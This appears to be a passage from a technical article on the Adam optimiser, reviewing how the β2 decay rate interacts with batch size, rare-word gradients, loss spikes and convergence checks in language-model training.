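Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam is still more widely used than AMSGrad despite AMSGrad's better guarantees. A practical reason is that well-tuned Adam usually performs about as well in experiments as AMSGrad and AdaShift, which both need more memory. ADOPT avoids the extra memory, but its gains vary with minibatch size and run length.

Raising β2 is another remedy for Adam, and it requires no new algorithm. When Semenov and colleagues retuned AdamW for their longest runs, β2 = 0.999 gave better results than the common 0.95.

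A guarantee of convergence hasn't been decisive either when developers have replaced Adam. Many of them switched to Muon for most of a model's parameters, although Muon also fails to converge on the same kind of three-step problem.

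## What this means for real training runs

The theory predicts that Adam needs a larger β2 when minibatches are smaller, and several studies of language models have found this pattern. But these studies measured loss or training speed, and neither shows on its own that Adam was moving toward the wrong point.

### The best β2 depends on the batch size

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. (This is not the Zhang of the convergence theorem.) For each batch size, they searched for the β2 that reached a set validation loss (the loss on held-out text) in the fewest steps. The table gives their results for the largest model, trained on sequences of 512 tokens. The last two columns convert β2 into the window of v.

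| Sequences per minibatch | Best β2 | Window, in steps | Window, in millions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 66 |
| 256 | 0.995 | 200 | 26 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 100 | 26 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 100 | 52 |
| 2,048 | 0.95 | 20 | 21 |
| 4,096 | 0.95 | 20 | 42 |
| 8,192 | 0.95 | 20 | 84 |
| 16,384 | 0.95 | 20 | 168 |

As the batch size increases to 4,096 sequences, the best averaging window for squared gradients shrinks fiftyfold in steps but stays between 21 and 66 million tokens. At larger batch sizes, the window covers more tokens only because the search for this model didn't include β2 values below 0.95.

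The results for the smaller models are less regular. For the 151-million-parameter model, the best β2 switches between 0.95 and 0.99 at large batch sizes with no clear trend. The results for the 604-million-parameter model may contain a copying error. They include a β2 of 0.998, which isn't on the list of tested values, and they nearly duplicate the values for another setting in the same table.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, saw the same effect while tuning models of 5 to 108 million parameters. With β2 fixed at 0.95, they got poor results with minibatches of 128 sequences or fewer. Adding β2 values of 0.99 and 0.999 to the search improved the small-batch runs. They argue that squared gradients from small minibatches are noisier, so v needs more smoothing.

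Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, turned the pattern into a rule: keep the half-life of v fixed in tokens. If the batch size changes from B to B′, the new β2 is

β2′ = β2^(B′/B)

Rescaling β2 for the minibatch size changes a value of 0.95 at 512 sequences to 0.95^(1/512), or about 0.9999, at one sequence. In an earlier experiment that kept β2 at 0.95, minibatches of 16 and 32 sequences did worse than minibatches of 128 and 256. When β2 was rescaled and nothing else was tuned, the small minibatches did as well as the large ones. With this rule, models of up to 1.3 billion parameters trained stably on one sequence at a time.

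### Slower training or a wrong resting point

Zhang and colleagues, who proved the convergence theorem for large β2, cite these studies as confirmation of their theory. The studies match the theory in the direction of the effect but not in its size. In the table, 1 − β2 shrinks by a factor of 50 when the batch size falls from 2,048 sequences to 64, which multiplies the number of minibatches n by 32. The theorem's threshold would shrink 1 − β2 by a factor of 32⁵, or about 34 million, and the estimate for random slopes of n and −1 would shrink it by 32², or about 1,000.

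The bias bound of Dereich and colleagues fits the measurements better. It is proportional to (1 − β2)/M, where M is the batch size, so keeping the bias constant requires 1 − β2 to grow in proportion to M. The rule of Marek and colleagues replaces β2 with β2^(B′/B) when the batch size changes from B to B′. This is almost exactly the same scaling, since β2^(B′/B) is close to 1 − (1 − β2)·B′/B when β2 is near 1. They leave open why a fixed half-life in tokens works across scales, and a constant bias is one possible reason.

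But the smoothing explanation leads to the same rule. If rare spikes dominate the squared gradients, the relative noise in v also depends on β2 and M mainly through (1 − β2)/M. We therefore can't use the scaling to tell whether Adam is biased or merely noisy.

The difference matters because noise alone slows Adam without sending it the wrong way. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, illustrate this with sign descent, which is Adam with β1 = β2 = 0. If the noise follows a bell curve, the average step in each parameter is

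erf(√(M/2) · |G|/σ)

step sizes in the correct direction. G is the full gradient, σ is the noise in a single example, and erf is a function that rises from 0 to 1. When G is a tenth of σ, the average step is 0.08 at M = 1 and 0.68 at M = 100. Small minibatches make progress more than eight times slower, but the direction is always right. Only skewed noise, with rare large gradients on one side, can reverse it.

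An experiment could distinguish slow progress from bias by training at a low and a high β2 for several durations, with the step size shrinking to zero each time. A gap in loss that closes with longer training would suggest slow progress, and one that persists would suggest bias. None of these studies reports that comparison. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues found that most settings for their 1.2-billion-parameter model had a loss below 2.8 by step 30,000, but the best setting then reached the target of 2.736 more than 5,000 steps before the next best. Bias would cause a late separation like this because it matters most when little other error is left, but noise would too, and the settings also differed in how they averaged the model's weights.

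The result closest to the predicted failure comes from Srećković and colleagues, who compared Adam with SGD using momentum. At small batch sizes, SGD started behind Adam but overtook it as training continued. SGD also finished ahead on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Both runs used about 16,000 tokens per minibatch and a β2 of 0.95, so v averaged squared gradients over only about 330,000 tokens, a sixty-fourth of the shortest window in the table.

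Marek and colleagues' results suggest that the low β2 was at least partly responsible for Adam's deficit. When they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on one sequence at a time with β2 rescaled, Adam did better than a standard AdamW baseline, while SGD only matched it. Raising β2 would reduce both bias and noise, so how much each contributed to the deficit remains unclear.

### Sign descent as a test of real gradients

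If most real gradients looked like the counterexample, methods that use only the gradient's sign would fail badly, because they give a rare large gradient no more weight than a small one. Orvieto and Gower tuned several such methods on a language model with 160 million parameters in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025). They report perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

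| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Adam | 21.9 |
| Sign descent with momentum | 23.2 |
| RMSprop | 27.0 |
| Sign descent without momentum | 36.8 |
| SGD with momentum, gradient clipped | 37.8 |
| SGD with momentum | 53.6 |

Sign descent with momentum closes 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam. Even without momentum, it does slightly better than clipped SGD. Zhang and colleagues, citing this paper among others, write that training fails when β1 and β2 are both close to zero. But a perplexity of 36.8 indicates poor performance rather than divergence.

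This is good evidence that the counterexample's pattern doesn't dominate large-batch training. It is weaker evidence about small minibatches, because each sign came from an average over about 524,000 tokens, and averaging removes much of the skew. It also provides little evidence about parameters that affect only a small part of the loss.

### Rare words

The failure needs rare large gradients that oppose common small ones in the same parameter. Language models have parameters like this in the output layer, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. (Models really use tokens, but words are easier to picture.)

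A language model's output bias for a word is a number added to that word's score in every context. If the model gives the word probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the bias is p − 1 when the word comes next and p when it doesn't. If the word appears once in a million tokens and p exactly matches that frequency, the gradient is almost −1 once in a million tokens and +0.000001 otherwise. These gradients average to zero, but Adam gives the rare one too little weight, so it should settle with p too low.

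The approximation for random draws gives the size of the error. Let K be the number of times the word appears, on average, within the window of v. If K is well above 1, the model underestimates the word's probability by a fraction of about

1/(2K) · (1 − β1)/(1 − β1·β2)

K depends only on the word's frequency and the number of tokens in the window, which is the quantity that Marek and colleagues keep fixed. For a word that appears once in a million tokens:

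- With 25 million tokens per minibatch, β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, K is 500 and the shortfall is 0.07%.
- With 33,000 tokens per minibatch, β1 = 0.95 and β2 = 0.999, K is 33 and the shortfall is 1.5%.
- With 33,000 tokens per minibatch and β2 = 0.95, K is 0.7. The approximation no longer holds, and v has usually forgotten the word's last appearance by the time the next one comes.

This inference relies on a simplified model in which p is the same in every context and tokens are independent. In real text, rare words cluster. A person's name, for example, may appear twenty times in one article and then not again for a billion tokens. Clustering leaves fewer independent appearances in the window, which would increase the error. None of the studies discussed here measured the shortfall.

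Input embeddings behave differently, because no small gradients oppose a rare token's large one. A longer window may still help them. Marek and colleagues report that the developers of PaLM, a Google language model, found that raising β2 during training improved the embeddings of rare tokens.

Most research on rare words finds that Adam helps models learn them. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) shows that under gradient descent, loss falls more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones, and that Adam and sign-based methods suffer less from this. The paper reproduces the effect in image classifiers and linear models by making some classes much rarer than others. It also proves, in a model with infinitely small steps, that gradient descent is slow on rare classes and sign descent is not.

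This doesn't contradict the counterexample, because it concerns how fast a parameter moves rather than where it stops. Suppose one word makes up 1% of the text and another appears once in a million tokens, and the model's probabilities for both are still far too low. The average gradient on the output bias is about 10,000 times smaller for the rare word, so SGD moves its bias 10,000 times more slowly. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size, so with 524,000 tokens per minibatch, it moves the rare word's bias about 59% as fast as the common word's. In a run of limited length, this speedup can matter far more than a final error of a percent or so.

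Srećković and colleagues qualify the class-imbalance explanation. They sorted tokens into ten groups by frequency and tracked the perplexity of each group. With 1,024 sequences per minibatch, SGD was behind Adam in every group and furthest behind on rare tokens, as Kunstner and colleagues would expect. With 64 sequences, SGD did not do especially badly on rare tokens, although the token frequencies were just as unbalanced. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* offers another explanation of Adam's advantage: in Transformers, the standard architecture of language models, the loss curves much more sharply in some blocks of parameters than in others, so one step size doesn't suit them all.

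Adam's gap in perplexity between rare and common tokens was larger at the small batch size, the opposite of SGD's trend. Theory predicts this if β2 stays at 0.95, because v then covers one-sixteenth as many tokens at 64 sequences as at 1,024. Repeating the small-batch run with β2 at about 0.997, so that v covers as many tokens as in the large-batch run, would show whether the short window was responsible.

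### When v reacts too slowly

A long window has a risk of its own. If gradients suddenly grow, v takes a long time to catch up, and Adam meanwhile takes steps that are too long. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 1 for thousands of steps, then jumps to 10 and stays there. With β1 = 0.9, the steps have these lengths, in units of the step size:

| Steps since the jump | β2 = 0.999 | β2 = 0.95 |
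|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 17 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

At β2 = 0.999, the steps become five times longer just when the loss has become steeper. If these steps move the parameters to an even steeper region, the gradients grow again before v has adjusted, and the loss can spike.

The longest possible step, whatever the gradients do, is

(1 − β1) / √((1 − β2)·(1 − β1²/β2))

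times the step size, provided β1² < β2. This is 7.3 at β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, and 1.17 at β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95. When β1 = β2 it is exactly 1, because both averages then give every past gradient the same weight.

There is less evidence that this happens in language models than there is on batch size. Orvieto and Gower cite two 2025 papers, by Cattaneo and Shigida and by Compagnoni and colleagues, for the finding that a lower β2 helps mitigate loss spikes. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues saw irregular spikes even though they clipped gradients, but most of those runs eventually trained well. They don't say whether β2 caused the spikes. Clipping the overall size of the gradient only partly protects against them, since the gradient of a single parameter can grow tenfold while the overall size barely changes.

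### Choosing β2

Shortening the averaging window lets v react sooner to changes in gradient size but makes it undercount rare gradients. Large minibatches make this tradeoff much milder, because a window of a few steps can still cover many tokens. With 25 million tokens per minibatch and β2 = 0.95, v reacts within tens of steps and still includes about 500 appearances of a one-in-a-million word. This may be why this value works well in the largest runs. It is a poor default for training on a single graphics card with a few thousand tokens per minibatch.

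Every study above that varied β2 at small batch sizes found that raising it, which lengthens the averaging window, helped. Marek and colleagues saw stable training even at β2 = 0.9999, and their rule is a reasonable starting point when changing the batch size of a working set-up. A β2 too low for the batch size could also explain why Adam failed in the ADOPT paper's small-batch GPT-2 run.

Raising β2 can do harm at large batch sizes. Orvieto and Gower trained more than 1,300 models, mostly with 128 to 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens per minibatch, and found that the best β2 rises with β1. A β2 of 0.9875 worked poorly with β1 = 0.9 but well with β1 = 0.975. Setting β1 = β2 always came within 0.3 points of the best perplexity, so they recommend it as the default for models of similar size.

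With β1 and β2 both at 0.95, Adam's bias on random draws is about a quarter smaller than with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, but still 26 times the bias at the original defaults of β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999. So in these runs, the setting with the least bias in theory did not have the lowest loss.

*Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (2024) sets Adam's two decay rates equal and finds that Adam then behaves much like sign descent with momentum. The usual values, 0.9 and 0.95, are nearly equal. Orvieto and Gower agree that the methods are similar, but in their tests Adam matched sign descent with three quarters of the training budget.

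Marek and colleagues hypothesise that a setting with more bias can still perform better because language-model training stops far from convergence. Developers with enough computing power to train a model until it stops improving usually get a lower loss by training a larger model on less data instead. Most of the remaining error then comes from stopping early, so a small shift in the point where training would eventually settle hardly matters. The argument is weaker for small models trained for much longer, and for repeated passes over a small dataset.

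### Checking a finished run

In the three-step problem, x stops at +1 and the loss stays flat, so the run looks finished even though the plain average of the three gradients is 1/3 for C = 3, not zero. This can also happen when the parameter isn't confined to an interval. In the mean-estimation example with values 10 and 0, RMSprop with β2 = 0.95 settles near 0.79 instead of 1, and the average gradient there is about −0.42.

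A flat loss curve can therefore mean that the parameters are near a stationary point, that Adam's bias is balancing a nonzero gradient, or that the step size has become too small for visible progress. Several checks could help distinguish these cases, but none of the language-model studies above tried them on a finished model, so their usefulness for real networks is inferred from the theory and from toy problems.

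To tell whether a run is near a stationary point or held in place by Adam's bias, you can freeze the parameters and keep feeding in random minibatches, with m and v updating as usual. Once m and v have forgotten the earlier part of training, you record the average gradient and the average of m/(√v + ε), the step Adam would have taken. If both are near zero, the parameters are near a stationary point. If only the average step is near zero, Adam's bias is holding the parameters in place. If neither is near zero, training was still making progress when it stopped. For AdamW, the average step must include the weight decay, which can also balance a gradient. The average gradient should use unclipped gradients, because clipping, like Adam, shrinks the effect of rare large ones.

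This check can need a lot of data. In the same example, individual gradients have a standard deviation of about 6, so it takes about 1,800 of them to distinguish an average of −0.42 from zero by three standard errors. At β2 = 0.999, the average is only about −0.008, and the same test takes about five million gradients.

In a model with many parameters, one can combine the evidence from all of them to check whether training has reached a stationary point. One way is to split the minibatches into two random halves, average the gradient over each, and take the dot product of the two averages. Because the noise in the two halves is independent, the expected dot product is the squared length of the full gradient. The squared length of a single average would also include noise, so it would be positive on average even at an exact stationary point.

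One option is to raise β2 or the batch size near the end of training. Dereich and colleagues' bound implies that either change moves Adam's resting point closer to the minimum on strongly convex problems. If the loss then falls, the reason is unclear without a comparison, because larger minibatches also reduce jitter and extra training alone may help. A fair test continues training from the same saved model with the old settings, with a higher β2, and with a smaller step size, using the same number of extra tokens each time. If only the run with the higher β2 improves, bias or a noisy v was probably keeping the loss high.

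Raising β2 abruptly can cause its own problems. If v has been averaging over 20 steps, it may be far too small for a parameter with rare gradients, and at β2 = 0.999 it would take hundreds of steps to recover. Updating v at the new β2 for a few thousand minibatches while holding the parameters fixed should avoid this.

**The overall loss can hide a large error on rare words.** If words making up 1% of the text all get half the probability they should, the average loss rises by only about 0.002 in the simplified model with one probability per word. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues measured a sampling error of about 0.003 when they evaluated a model on 3.3 million tokens, so an increase of 0.002 would be easy to miss. Grouping tokens by frequency, as Srećković and colleagues did, and tracking the loss for each group makes such an error easier to see.

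A more direct test is to compare how often a group of rare words appears in the training text with the average probability the model gives them. If the model has output biases, the difference equals the average gradient of those biases, summed over the group. An average probability below the words' actual frequency would match the direction of Adam's bias. The comparison is only indirect for the many models without output biases. High loss on rare words isn't by itself evidence against Adam, since words with few examples are harder to learn with any optimiser.

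**Switching to SGD or AMSGrad late in training can help test whether Adam's bias is limiting progress.** SGD doesn't have this bias, and neither does AMSGrad once its running maximum of v stops changing. If switching to either one lowers the loss further than continuing with Adam on an equally well-tuned schedule, Adam's bias is a plausible explanation. A lack of improvement is only weak evidence against this explanation, particularly with SGD, which can learn rare words very slowly at large batch sizes. AMSGrad's maximum should start from the current v, because starting from the largest v of the whole run could make its steps too short for a useful test.

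If any of these tests lowers the loss, the old settings had left it higher than necessary. The point where training now settles may still not be the best one, because a deep network has many stationary points.

### New inputs

Even a run that passes every check has only converged on its training objective, which is an average over the training data and doesn't measure how the model behaves on other inputs. Srećković and colleagues recall that, until about 2018, SGD with momentum had a reputation for better accuracy on unseen data, while people used Adam mainly for speed and quick comparisons.

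Large language models see most of their text only once, so their training loss is usually close to their loss on new text from the same sources. Neither loss measures well how the model does on inputs that are rare or absent in those sources. If the loss rises by 1 on one token in a thousand, the average rises by only 0.001. Errors on kinds of input that never appear in the training data don't affect the training loss at all. Developers have to test rare and absent inputs directly, whichever optimiser they used.
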